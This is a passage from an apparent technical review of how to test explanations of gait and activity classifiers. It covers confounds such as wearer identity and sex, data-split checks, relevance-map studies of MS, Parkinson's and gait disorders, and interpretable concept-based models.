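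In an earlier stage, the same model is trained to distinguish wearers. Using data from about 324,000 people, it learns to give similar internal values to 15-second segments from the same person and different values to segments from different people. This is a sensible way to capture stable traits, which often relate to health. But a developer who fine-tunes such a model on a few dozen patients starts with features that already distinguish them well, so a random split would be especially misleading.

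Li and colleagues could not rule out that some participants in one of their pretraining datasets also appeared in a test dataset. Such an overlap would not leak labels, but it could make the test easier than one on people the model has never encountered.

### Why a heatmap can miss a shortcut

The jumps in Aquino and colleagues' data were easy to spot because they occurred where no real movement could produce them. Reliance on the wearer's identity is harder to detect because the identifying features are part of the steps themselves. In Hoitz and colleagues' LRP analysis, the first 30% of the stance phase, just after the foot lands, was the most relevant for identifying a person. A disease that changes how someone puts a foot down would affect the same samples.

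Suppose a study has ten patients, and several of them have always landed heavily on their heels. One network detects the irregular landings that the disease causes, and another detects the heavy heel strikes. The attribution maps for both networks highlight the landing, both pass a deletion test, and a clinician would find both plausible. The maps show which part of the signal each network used, but not which property of the landing.

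Horst and colleagues propose that a person's most distinctive gait features could be a starting point for therapy and might be early signs of an impairment. The same limit applies here because their models learned only what distinguishes one healthy person from another, so a feature's high relevance doesn't indicate whether it is harmful.

### A sequence of checks

A developer can test the same classifier on several data splits, each stricter than the last. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) describes such a design for recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease, including a safety gap between training and test stretches of one recording. The table adds testing at a new site as a final step.

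| Test windows come from | What they can share with the training data |
| --- | --- |
| Random positions | Samples, recording, person, device and site |
| A separate stretch of the same recording | Recording, person, device and site |
| Another recording of the same person | Person, device and site |
| New people | Device and site |
| A new site with other devices | None of these |

If accuracy drops between the first two rows, overlapping or adjacent windows are inflating the first result. A drop between the third and fourth rows suggests that the model relies on the wearer's identity. The comparison is fair only if the training sets are about the same size and, where possible, the tests include the same people.

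A developer can test for a suspected cue by training the same type of network on the same windows to predict the person, device, sex or site. For device, sex and site, this test also needs a subject-wise split, or the network could identify people and infer the cue from their identity. If the prediction fails, the cue is probably not an easy shortcut, but the original classifier may ignore the cue even if the prediction succeeds. Probing that classifier's internal values for the cue, as Khaertdinov and Asteriadis did for identity, gives somewhat more direct evidence. The developer can also predict the diagnosis from the cue alone. If sex or length of recording predicts it almost as well as the classifier does, the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that it relies on movement.

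**Shuffle the labels.** For a diagnosis, Chaibub Neto and colleagues' procedure measures how much a random split rewards identity. Alve also shuffles diagnoses between people but keeps the subject-wise split, to find out whether the result could be chance. With B shuffles, of which k score at least as high as the true labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

In the depression data, none of 201 shuffles matched the true score, so p = 1/202, or about 0.005. Each shuffle has to repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of model. In simulated data with no real effect, choosing the best of eight models before shuffling gave false positives 24% of the time, compared with 4% when every shuffle repeated the choice. Treating windows as independent gave false positives in 70–80% of the simulations, even though the split was subject-wise.

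Activity labels change within a person, so this kind of shuffling does not apply directly. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted shuffles might solve this, but leave them for future work. One option is to shuffle labels within each person. Suppose one person walks in 80% of windows and sits in the rest, and another does the reverse. After shuffling, a classifier that recognises the wearer can still be right 80% of the time by guessing each person's usual activity, while a classifier that doesn't recognise the wearer can reach only 50%.

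Developers should compare relevance maps and scores between groups with the same label. If healthy people with one phone get different relevance maps from healthy people with another, the classifier may be responding to the phone. To support that conclusion, the difference should be larger than the one between two random halves of the same group. Comparing scores is also necessary because a shortcut can raise the score for impaired gait without changing where the relevance falls.

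A developer can remove a cue from the data and retrain the network. Subtracting each window's mean removes a constant sensor bias, and the developer can leave out windows with impossible jumps. Retraining shows whether a network can classify activities without the cue, whereas changing only the test data shows whether the current network depends on it. The retrained network needs the same checks, since it may have learned another shortcut.

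If accuracy drops after retraining on data with the mean subtracted, the original model may have relied on sensor bias or on posture, since subtracting the mean removes information about both. A stooped posture may be a real symptom. To distinguish the two explanations, the developer needs recordings in which the device doesn't track the diagnosis, such as recordings of healthy volunteers with the clinic's phone and patients with their own.

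## Turning relevance scores into statements about movement and disease

Suppose a network that detects a gait disorder has passed these checks, and its attributions give high relevance to patients' footfalls. A clinician would like to know whether the network responds to irregular steps, for example. As with the heavy heel strikes, high relevance at a footfall doesn't identify the property the network used. Researchers have to compare the same part of the step across many people, guess which property matters, measure it, and test the guess on new data.

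### Aligning gait cycles

A gait cycle runs from when a foot lands until the same foot lands again, so it contains two steps. The foot is on the ground for about 60% of the cycle (the stance phase) and in the air for the rest (the swing phase). *Interpretable machine learning comprehensive human gait deterioration analysis* (Alharthi, 2024) divides these phases into seven intervals, including the loading response, when the leg takes the body's weight, and terminal stance, when the heel rises.

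Researchers usually align cycles by cutting the recording at each landing and resampling every piece to 101 points, from 0% to 100% of the cycle. At 50 samples a second, a one-second cycle has 50 samples and a 1.2-second cycle has 60. If the foot leaves the ground 60% of the way through each cycle, it does so at sample 30 in the first and sample 36 in the second, but at point 60 in both after resampling. Researchers can resample the relevance scores in the same way, but they then have to scale the scores down, because resampling 50 scores to 101 points roughly doubles their sum.

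Percentages are comparable only if they refer to the same interval of walking. A force plate records only the stance phase, so 20% of a force curve is about 12% of the full gait cycle.

Resampling also removes the duration of each cycle. A network that received ordinary windows may have relied on how quickly people stepped, but the aligned maps will not show this. Cycle duration should therefore stay in the analysis as a separate measurement.

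Events within a cycle don't always occur at the same percentage. Dynamic time warping deals with this by letting one sample in either signal match several in the other. For signals x and y, it fills in a table of costs

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1))

and follows the cheapest route through it. For the signals (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), the total cost is zero, because both contain one peak of the same height. A sample-by-sample average would be (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a lower and wider peak than in either signal, whereas an average after warping keeps the peak at 1.

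However, warping also removes differences in timing, so the uneven walker from earlier would match the even walker almost perfectly. An average made this way can't show whether irregular timing matters.

### Averaging over people

Slijepcevic and colleagues computed relevance for each recording and then averaged the maps for each class. They explained the score of the correct class even when the model had predicted another, so the averages include recordings that the model misclassified. Creagh and colleagues averaged first, using dynamic time warping to combine 2,000 windows from each group. They then computed relevance for the averaged signal, which was not a recording of anyone's walking.

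Averaging patients' relevance maps can give a different result from averaging their signals first and then computing a map. Suppose a disease makes the push-off too strong in half of the patients and too weak in the rest, and the network's disease score rises with any departure from normal. Each patient's map has high relevance at the push-off. But the deviations cancel out in the average signal, so its push-off is normal, its disease score is low, and its map shows little relevance.

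When maps are averaged, positive and negative scores cancel. If the landing has a relevance of 0.4 in half of the patients and −0.4 in the others, the average is zero. Plotting the spread, or the share of people with positive relevance, would reveal this. Giving each person equal weight also helps. For this reason, Filtjens, Ginis and colleagues took six gait cycles from nearly every patient in *Modelling and identification of characteristic kinematic features preceding freezing of gait* (2021).

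Sometimes the attribution rule fixes part of the result in advance. Son and Shin (2026), in *3D Digital Twin Visualization of Multiclass GRF-Based Gait Disorder Classification*, describe a network that sorts walking into 12 classes from the forces under both feet. The network adds together its internal values for the left and right sides, and the researchers divide the relevance at that step equally between them. If the left side had contributed 3 to the sum and the right side 1, each would still get 2. This equal split therefore can't show that both legs matter equally to the network.

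### Naming a property and testing it

A time-frequency plot can suggest what distinguishes the moments that a relevance map highlights. Creagh and colleagues made theirs with a wavelet transform, which slides a short burst of oscillation along the signal and measures how well the two match at each moment. The transform then stretches or compresses the burst to measure other frequencies. Beside a relevance map, the plot shows which frequencies were strong when relevance was high. It doesn't show which of them the network used, because a footfall contains both the slow rhythm of walking and faster vibrations.

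The next step is to measure the suspected feature. For irregular steps, the measure could be the standard deviation of the time between footfalls. A researcher can then stretch and compress the signal between footfalls until the intervals are equal, and run the network again. In an invented example, this lowers the score for impaired gait from 2.0 to 0.8. Stretching also distorts the shape of the signal, so the test needs a control that distorts it by a similar amount but leaves the footfalls in place. If the control lowers the score only to 1.9, most of the drop is due to the change in timing.

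This only shows how the network behaves. Testing whether patients really walk less evenly requires new participants whose recordings nobody used to train the network or choose the feature. The researcher should define the feature before looking at the new participants' data, because anyone who tests 20 features unrelated to the disease at the 5% significance level can expect one to differ between the groups by chance.

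| Statement | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance is highest at footfalls | Aligned maps from many people, with their spread |
| The network responds to uneven steps | The score changes when the gaps change and little else does |
| People with the disease walk less evenly | Gaps measured in new participants |
| Uneven steps are a sign of the disease | A difference that remains between people of similar speed, age and sex, and that other gait problems do not produce equally |

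There may also be no single property that explains a classifier's decisions. *Similarity Gait Networks with XAI for Parkinson's Disease Classification* describes a classifier that distinguished 51 people with Parkinson's disease from 53 healthy people with an AUROC of 0.87. It took 132 features to account for 95% of the total SHAP importance, so a summary that named only the top feature would leave out most of what the classifier used.

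### Multiple sclerosis: steps and fast disturbances

Creagh and colleagues had two-minute phone recordings from 24 healthy people, 52 with mild MS and 21 with moderate MS. They compared a support vector machine on handcrafted features, a network trained from scratch, and networks pretrained to recognise everyday activities. They pretrained these last networks on either the UCI smartphone data or another public dataset, WISDM, then retrained part of each network on the MS recordings. The table gives the share of people each classifier labelled correctly, tested only on people who were not in its training data. The last two rows are calculated from the group sizes and the number of men and women in each group.

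| Classifier | Healthy or mild | Mild or moderate | Healthy or moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features, support vector machine | 0.671 | 0.849 | 0.800 |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.658 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Network transferred from UCI data | 0.776 | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| Network transferred from WISDM | 0.763 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| Always choosing the larger group | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
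| Best guess from sex alone | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.711 |

Transfer clearly helped to distinguish healthy people from those with mild MS. The network transferred from the UCI data classified 59 of 76 people correctly, compared with 51 for the handcrafted features. The two classifiers without transfer did slightly worse than labelling everyone as having mild MS, so there would be little point in interpreting a relevance map from either of them for this task.

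The sex imbalance mentioned earlier is a serious problem for the same comparison. Most of the healthy participants were men and most of those with mild MS were women, so a rule that labelled every man healthy and every woman as having MS would classify 54 of the 76 people correctly. The best network did better, so sex alone can't explain its accuracy, but it could explain much of it. Creagh and colleagues mention the imbalance as a limitation.

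The comparison between mild and moderate MS is more convincing because the share of men was almost the same in both groups (31% and 33%). The transferred networks classified 90–92% of people correctly, and sex gives no help here. Walking speed could still matter, since the moderate group took an average of 7.9 seconds to walk 25 feet and the mild group took 5.3. MS does slow walking, but so do many other conditions.

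The relevance maps linked moderate MS to high-frequency disturbances around the steps, and the network's mistakes fit this pattern. When the network wrongly labelled someone as having moderate MS, the signal usually contained similar disturbances, and LRP gave them high relevance. People with MS whom it labelled as healthy tended to have clear, regular-looking steps. This is better evidence that the network relies on the disturbances than the correctly labelled examples alone, because the disturbances went with the network's label even when it was wrong.

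The "high frequency" disturbances were probably between about 3.5 Hz and 17 Hz, because the researchers describe normal gait as lying below about 3.5 Hz and had removed everything above about 17 Hz. Sharp footfalls also produce components in this range, so the disturbances could reflect the shape of the footfall, an unsteady leg or a phone moving in its belt.

Preprocessing may have added to them. The researchers scaled the signals to unit variance, which enlarges everything in a weak signal, including vibration. As an invented example, suppose vibration has a standard deviation of 0.05 g in two people, whose walking rhythms have standard deviations of 0.20 g and 0.10 g. After scaling, the vibration is 0.24 in the first person and 0.45 in the second. Scaling alone could therefore make the signal of someone who walks gently look more disturbed.

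Creagh and colleagues suggest a link between these disturbances and gait variability, but that is a further inference, because shaking during each step is different from variation between steps. A person can take jerky steps at even intervals. A 2.56-second window also contains only about four gaps between steps, so the network had little information about variability when classifying each window.

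In an earlier study by the same researchers, the handcrafted features that supported the same conclusion included the energy and predictability of the signal between 1.5 and 3.3 Hz and the strength of the gait rhythm relative to noise. These features are already named and measurable, so they are good candidates for interpreting the relevance scores. However, both studies used the same participants, so any bias in the sample would affect both results.

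The researchers judged the maps only by eye, and they used an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. A patient's map could therefore highlight the disturbances and leave out clear steps that had lowered the MS score. A direct test would be to filter out everything above 3.5 Hz in the moderate group's recordings and check whether the network still recognised them. Filtering also changes the sharpness of the footfalls, so a second test could add a realistic disturbance between footfalls to see whether the score rises.

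### Gait disorders: relevance and group differences

Slijepcevic and colleagues used a more formal comparison than visual inspection. Their data came from 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders and 62 healthy people, who walked over two force plates. Each of the 970 recordings contained three forces under each foot (vertical, forward-backward and sideways), each resampled to 101 points, giving 606 inputs. They interpreted only the models that separated healthy people from patients, because accuracy was below 80% when the models also had to distinguish between the disorders.

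To find out where the two groups' forces differed, they used statistical parametric mapping (SPM), which works on whole curves. At each point of the stance phase, it computes

t = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard error of the difference

Suppose the second peak of the vertical force averages 1.12 times body weight in the healthy group and 1.02 in the patients, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both (invented numbers). With 62 and 132 people, the standard error is 0.0123 and t is 8.1. The effect size, which does not grow automatically with the number of people, is

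r = √(t² / (t² + degrees of freedom))

With 192 degrees of freedom, r is 0.51.

Testing each of 101 points separately at the 5% level would produce about five false positives on average. Dividing the level by 101 would be too strict, because neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly the same. SPM uses random field theory to find a threshold that only 5% of equally smooth random curves would exceed at one or more points. The researchers can then mark the parts of the stance phase where t is above this threshold.

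In most cases, the parts with high relevance also differed significantly between the groups. After the researchers rescaled all forces to the same range, the correlation between effect size and total relevance was 0.73. Without rescaling, it was 0.61, partly because SPM also found significant differences in the horizontal forces, which had hardly any relevance in those maps.

This agreement shows that the highlighted parts of the signal contain information about the groups. It doesn't prove that the relevance scores are faithful to the model, because SPM never uses the model. The effect-size curve itself, presented as an "explanation", would get a perfect correlation without a classifier. Rescaling a force multiplies the difference between the groups and its standard error by the same number, so the t-values don't change. SPM therefore gave the same result for both sets of models, even though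 LRP indicated that they used different forces. If LRP was right, the lower correlation of 0.61 reflects what the models had learned rather than a worse explanation.

A faithful map can also highlight places where SPM finds no difference between groups. In the earlier example, some patients push off too strongly and others too weakly, but the group averages are equal, so t is zero. A network can still separate the patients from healthy people by how far each push-off is from normal.

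Both methods can also highlight the same confound. The patients walked 10–17% slower on average than the healthy group, depending on the disorder, and 79% of them were men, compared with 45% of the healthy group. Slower walking weakens the push-off even without an injury. Slijepcevic and colleagues acknowledge that walking speed and body mass could have affected the forces. Comparing patients with healthy people who walk at the same speed would help separate the effects of speed from those of the disorder.

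A gait expert with more than ten years' experience also interpreted the maps. For hip disorders, relevance was highest in the vertical force as the leg took the body's weight and again near the end of stance. The expert suggested that patients load a painful hip cautiously. For knee disorders, the expert pointed to limited bending and straightening of the knee throughout stance. For ankle disorders, the expert suggested that the relevance came from changes just before the affected foot leaves the ground and from changes in the braking force as the other foot lands.

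These hypotheses are plausible and involve measurable movements. But an expert can probably think of a reason for relevance at almost any point in the stance phase. A stricter test would have several experts match each map to a disorder, with the labels removed and maps from untrained networks mixed in with the real ones.

In the one test that changed the models' input, the researchers set the horizontal forces to zero and trained the models again. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for the unscaled data and 1.6 for the rescaled data, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The similar losses don't necessarily contradict the very different maps, because the retrained models could have used other signals instead. To test the original models, the researchers could have swapped the horizontal forces between patients and healthy people without retraining.

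The first and last 5% of the vertical force are a good place for such a test. They had high relevance for the support vector machine and a simple neural network, but not for the convolutional network. Slijepcevic and colleagues suggest balance problems or measurement noise as possible reasons, and only balance problems would interest a clinician.

### Freezing of gait: the last stride before a freeze

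An explanation is easier to put into words when the inputs are joint angles. Filtjens and colleagues used cameras that tracked markers on the body to record walking and turning in 14 people with Parkinson's disease who experienced freezing, 14 with Parkinson's who did not, and 14 healthy people. Only seven participants froze in view of the cameras, and one of them accounted for 18 of the 56 episodes.

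The network had to recognise the last complete gait cycle before a freeze. Its input was the side-view angles of the hip, knee and ankle at 101 points in the cycle. The researchers compared the 56 cycles before freezes with 108 other cycles from the 14 people with freezing, matching the type of turn where they could. Because these people's gait was abnormal much of the time, the network could not succeed just by recognising Parkinson's disease.

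In tests on people left out of training, the network's average accuracy was 86.8%. A linear support vector machine reached 85.9%, and the difference was not significant. The network also wrongly predicted a freeze in 27 of 4,679 cycles from the other two groups.

In the cycles before a freeze, LRP gave high relevance to a knee that stayed straight while the foot was on the ground and then bent less than usual as the leg swung forward, and to an ankle that stayed at a fixed angle during the swing. These patterns are easy to measure, for example as the largest knee angle during swing, in degrees. Filtjens and colleagues cite earlier research in which the joints' range of motion was 31–61.5% smaller before a freeze. As with SPM, this is evidence that the movement changes, but it doesn't show that the network relied on the change.

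The knee's importance may also come partly from the labels. The researchers defined the start of a freeze as the start of delayed knee bending, and they used the knee angle and the camera recordings to find it. If they placed the start slightly too late, the cycle labelled as "before the freeze" would already contain part of the freeze. The network would then be detecting a freeze that had begun, which is less useful for warning the patient. Labels from people who could see only the video, not the knee angle, would help rule this out.

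The analysis was most useful for understanding a failure. The network missed all five freezes of one participant, who walked with a severe stoop and strongly bent hips and knees. In the relevance map, this bending counted as evidence for normal walking. In most other people, a bent knee during swing was a sign that no freeze was coming, but for this person it was their usual posture. This suggests that subtracting each person's usual joint angles from the input should reduce such mistakes, though the researchers did not test it.

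Other errors remain ambiguous. Of the network's 12 false alarms among people with freezing, seven came from two participants who had frozen only outside the cameras' view. These participants may have been close to freezing during the recorded cycles, or the network may have been wrong.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, a systematic review by Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), includes all three of these studies. It lists only one of its 31 studies as having measured whether the explanations matched the model's behaviour. The true number is probably a little higher. For example, the review includes the 2024 study by Alharthi, which added noise and removed relevant inputs to choose between versions of LRP. Most of the studies evidently had no such test, yet every study received a quality score of at least 83% in the review.

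The review's search ended in October 2024. Some later studies do test their explanations, but there is no comparable survey to show whether they are typical.

In *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) altered infants' recorded spontaneous movements to see how a classifier responded. The classifier, an ensemble of 70 networks, estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from the positions of an infant's joints on video. They used CAM and Grad-CAM to find the most relevant joints. They then made either these joints or all the others move faster or slower, keeping the limbs' proportions realistic, and ran the classifier again. Their earlier study used constant shifts, which don't change the speed of movement. The new method could also work for gait.

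In low-risk recordings, CAM ranked the arms and right leg highest. Slowing them raised the median predicted risk from 0.02 to 0.20, while slowing all the other joints raised it only to about 0.05. With Grad-CAM, slowing the top-ranked joints raised the risk less than slowing the others did (to 0.09 compared with 0.12).

For the high-risk recordings, the results contradicted both methods' rankings. CAM and Grad-CAM ranked joints around the head and neck highest, but changing the speed of these joints hardly affected the predicted risk of 0.89. Speeding up the other joints, including those in the arms, hips and legs, lowered the predicted risk to between 0.36 and 0.15 in the CAM experiment and to below 0.20 in the Grad-CAM experiment. Changing the joint angles gave a similar but weaker result.

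Pellano and colleagues still conclude that both methods capture important movement cues. Their results for high-risk infants don't support this very well, although the comparison was uneven. With CAM, the top-ranked group contained only the head, so the other group had far more joints. Head movements might also matter in a way that changing speed or angle did not test. Changing equal numbers of joints would have made the comparison fairer.

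The experiment was more successful at showing that the classifier responds to movement speed. Slower limb movements raised the predicted risk and faster ones lowered it, whichever attribution method had chosen the joints. The researchers established this by changing speed directly. Some of the altered movements were much faster than is typical in the training data, so the results for moderate changes are more trustworthy than those for extreme ones.

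Alharthi, Al Ayidh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion*, used a deletion test to compare versions of LRP. Their networks classified the walking speed of 50 healthy adults from body markers, muscle activity and forces. The best network's F1 score was 96.6% with randomly split recordings and 95.9% when each test used ten new people, so recognising the wearer gave it little advantage.

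However, slow walkers take longer to complete a gait cycle, and the researchers padded the shorter recordings with zeros to equal length. The point where the zeros begin could therefore indicate walking speed. If the network used this point, an attribution that highlighted it would pass a deletion test but show nothing about how people move. Resampling the recordings to a common length or cutting them to the same duration would remove this cue.

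Other recent work judges explanations by whether they seem sensible. In *BioGait-VLM* (2026), a model writes a rationale for its gait assessments. Four specialists rated the rationales on scales from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, and their comments favoured the ones with specific measurements. The paper concludes that adding measurements in text form makes the system transparent. The ratings are good evidence that specialists prefer such rationales, but a rationale can include a correct joint angle that had no effect on the model's assessment. One could test this by changing the angle in the input and checking whether the assessment changes.

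Some papers also still describe their findings with too much certainty. *Explainable multimodal feature fusion networks for Parkinson's disease prediction* (Ravichandran, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) says its analysis "confirms" that uneven forces during walking are a key contributor to the predictions. An attribution can suggest this, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies how even the forces are.

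The best recent studies are better than those from 2020 and 2021 because they change a movement or an internal feature and measure the effect. Chi and colleagues' work on freezing, which names features for shuffling and trembling, is another example. It is much less clear that ordinary practice has improved.

Measuring the named property in new patients remains the least developed step. None of the three older studies did this for the movements its maps suggested, and Pellano and colleagues leave validating limb speed clinically to future research. Suitable data on freezing may now be easier to obtain. Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026) report a validation study across several centres in *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*. With recordings on that scale, and some way to estimate joint angles from the sensors, researchers could check whether the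 knee bends less in the last stride before a freeze.

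## Building classifiers whose reasons can be read directly

Most of the methods described so far aim to explain a network after it has been trained. A developer can instead design a classifier so that people can follow its reasons in the calculation itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argues that developers should do this whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life, as in medicine or criminal justice.

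### Rudin's argument and the replies

An explanation that people can read is usually simpler than the network. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the network could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the network on 90% of decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which ones.

Even an explanation that always gives the same output as the model may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may have used only those. Similarly, a simple model could reproduce a gait network's diagnoses from walking speed even if the network used how uneven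 the steps were, as long as slow walkers also tended to walk unevenly.

Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog. For an activity classifier, the maps for walking and climbing stairs might both highlight the footfalls. Readers would miss this overlap in papers that show only the map for the correct label, so developers should also compute maps for some of the other labels.

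Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful features, although black boxes are usually defended as more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it led the researchers to correct errors in the data.

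The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against methods such as LIME, which replace the network with a simpler model. It is weaker against a limited statement based on an experiment, such as "Swapping the gyroscope channels changes 40% of the labels", which can be true without reproducing the whole network.

The claim about accuracy depends on having meaningful features, which raw acceleration samples are not. The evidence from activity recognition is mixed. Handcrafted features did better than raw-signal networks in Bento and colleagues' tests but worse than Yuan and colleagues' pretrained network.

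Another problem is that a readable reason may depend on a step that can't be read. "Impaired, because this person shuffles" is easy to understand, but if a network detects the shuffling, the features it uses to do so are still hidden. Kundu and colleagues add that built-in explanations tend to be more faithful than those computed afterwards, but often need carefully designed representations and are harder to transfer to other datasets.

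### Recognising an activity by its steps

A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have named, called concepts, and then chooses a label using only those predictions. For photographs of birds, the concepts might be beak colour and wing length. Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *X-CHAR*, adapted this design to activities that consist of several steps, where the order matters. Their network works in three stages:

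1. Convolutional layers process each sensor separately and then combine the results.
2. A recurrent layer, which uses both earlier and later parts of the signal, gives the probability of each concept at every time step. These probabilities are the bottleneck.
3. A final classifier receives the probabilities and outputs the label of the whole activity.

To train the second stage, someone has to write down which steps occurred and in what order, but not when each one began and ended. The training program considers every possible timing a that would produce the correct sequence C from the signal X, and adds up their probabilities:

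p(C | X) = Σ Π pₜ(aₜ | X), with the product over time steps t and the sum over timings a

The network can also output a "blank" for moments when nothing relevant happens. In an invented example, a recording has two time steps and the correct sequence is just "oral care". The network gives oral care a probability of 0.6 at the first step and 0.7 at the second, and gives the remaining probability to the blank. Oral care at both steps has a probability of 0.42, oral care followed by a blank has 0.18, and a blank followed by oral care has 0.28. All three timings give the correct sequence, so its probability is their sum, 0.88. Training raises this probability and the accuracy of the final label together.

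The reader sees the label, the most likely sequence of steps, and the most similar sequence from the training data with a different label. In the nursing dataset, for example, "oral care, cleaning, blood glucose test" counts as unsanitary because the nurse cleans the patient before finishing the other tasks. Swapping the last two steps gives an acceptable sequence, so the comparison makes the reason for the label clear.

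The table compares the F1 scores of X-CHAR, the same network without the bottleneck, and a concept bottleneck model that ignores order. The last column is the average number of changes needed to correct X-CHAR's sequence.

| Dataset | X-CHAR | Without the bottleneck | Bottleneck without order | X-CHAR's concept accuracy | Changes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursing (accelerometer) | 96.98 | 96.95 | 92.44 | 89% | 0.15 |
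| Opportunity (body-worn sensors) | 83.57 | 83.82 | 77.26 | 67% | 1.54 |
| Restaurant (sound) | 98.86 | 98.86 | 90.32 | 98% | 0.10 |

Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy, but they created the nursing and restaurant examples by joining clips of single activities in fixed orders. The order defines the label, so a correct list of steps contains everything the classifier needs. The Opportunity dataset is a more realistic test because people carried out whole activities, such as making a sandwich. X-CHAR lost only 0.25 points there, but the test data came from one person, and about a third of the predicted concepts were wrong.

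The list of steps also doesn't fully show what determines the label. The final classifier uses the full table of probabilities, and a separate procedure derives the list from that table. If oral care has a probability of 0.55 in one recording and 0.95 in another, the lists may be identical, but the classifier could treat the two recordings differently.

The researchers checked that test recordings with the same list of steps as their explanation always had the same label, but this doesn't show that the listed steps caused the label. A more direct test would set the probabilities to 0 or 1 according to the list, run the final classifier again and check whether the label stays the same.

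### Concepts that the network learns for itself

Labelling concepts takes work, even when the labels don't need exact times. A self-explaining neural network avoids this work by learning its own concepts. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie, 2026) describes one that screens for the disease using 1.28-second windows of 16-channel data from eight force sensors under each foot.

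A convolutional network first summarises the window in 128 numbers. One branch turns these into 16 concept values, h₁ to h₁₆, and another turns them into 16 weights, θ₁ to θ₁₆. The score is

z = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ₁₆h₁₆

and a small final network converts z into a probability of Parkinson's disease. Extra terms in the loss function encourage the concepts to differ from one another, and keep the weights small and similar between windows.

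The reader sees how much each concept contributed to the score. For one patient, concept 10 contributed about 2.7, concept 1 about 2.1 and concept 13 about 1.6. The 16 contributions add up exactly to z, so this part of the explanation is not approximate. But the weights come from a network and can change from window to window, and the explanation doesn't show why a weight has a particular value.

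The explanation is useful only if the concepts mean something. Farfoura and colleagues call concept 1 "push-off power reduction", concept 10 "balance and lateral stability disruption" and concept 12 "step length variability". Clinicians would recognise these names, but the evidence for them is poor. The researchers chose the names after training, partly by correlating each concept with the force under different regions of the feet. All the correlations were below 0.16, so the force in any one region accounted for less than 3% of the variation in a concept. Concept 1 correlated most strongly with force under the right midfoot, although people push off mainly with the front of the foot. "Step length variability" is especially doubtful, because the sensors measure force, not distance, and each window contains only about two steps.

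The paper also describes its concepts inconsistently. Its abstract lists disrupted midfoot loading among the three most important, while the results list push-off and balance instead. One passage says concept 12 is negative in patients and positive in healthy people, and another says the reverse. The researchers acknowledge that neurologists have not validated the concept names, and suggest having experts label some reference windows. They could also calculate push-off force directly from the recordings and check whether concept 1 correlates with it.

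The network's AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.914 for the same convolutional network with an ordinary output and 0.926 for the best of the four comparison models. The researchers conclude that the design does not reduce accuracy. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.867 to 0.964, which is too wide to rule out a loss of a few points.

A more serious problem is that Farfoura and colleagues may have tested the network on patients it was trained on. They report 306 subjects and say that they split the data by subject, but Hausdorff (2008), in *Gait in Parkinson's Disease*, describes the dataset as containing 93 patients and 73 healthy people. *Deep Learning-Based Parkinson’s Disease Classification Using RGB Plantar Pressure Gait Images* counts 306 recordings from 165 participants, and some patients have seven recordings each. If Farfoura and colleagues treated each recording as a different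 subject, the same patients could appear in both training and testing, and the AUROC would partly measure how well the network recognises people. The dataset also pools three studies with different protocols, according to *LLM-Guided Adaptive Cost Calibration in Active Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biosignals*, and the network could use those differences as another shortcut.

### When a concept carries more than its name

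Even when people define a concept in advance, its score can carry information beyond the concept itself. This is called leakage. Suppose a hypothetical network scores shuffling from 0 to 1, and a final classifier uses the score to diagnose a gait disorder. The score is 0.71 when healthy people shuffle and 0.79 when patients shuffle. A reader would interpret both scores as "probably shuffling", but the classifier can separate the groups with a threshold of 0.75. If the difference comes from the phone used at the clinic, the explanation would attribute the diagnosis to shuffling when it depended on the phone.

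Training can encourage leakage because any extra information in the concept scores helps to predict the label. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that a concept's score can also contain extra information about other concepts. For example, a shuffling score might also reveal whether the person is turning.

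*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding the scores to 0 or 1, which would remove the difference between 0.71 and 0.79. However, *Measuring Leakage* cites evidence that a weaker form of leakage occurs even with yes-or-no concepts. For instance, a network could wrongly label windows as shuffling only when the error helps it predict the diagnosis.

A developer can test for leakage by intervening on the concepts, which means replacing the predicted values with the correct ones and running only the final classifier. If the classifier uses the concepts as their names suggest, correcting them should usually make its labels more accurate. In the example, both scores become 1, so the classifier can no longer separate patients from healthy people. Its accuracy falls even though the concept values are correct, which shows that it relied on something other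 than the named concepts.

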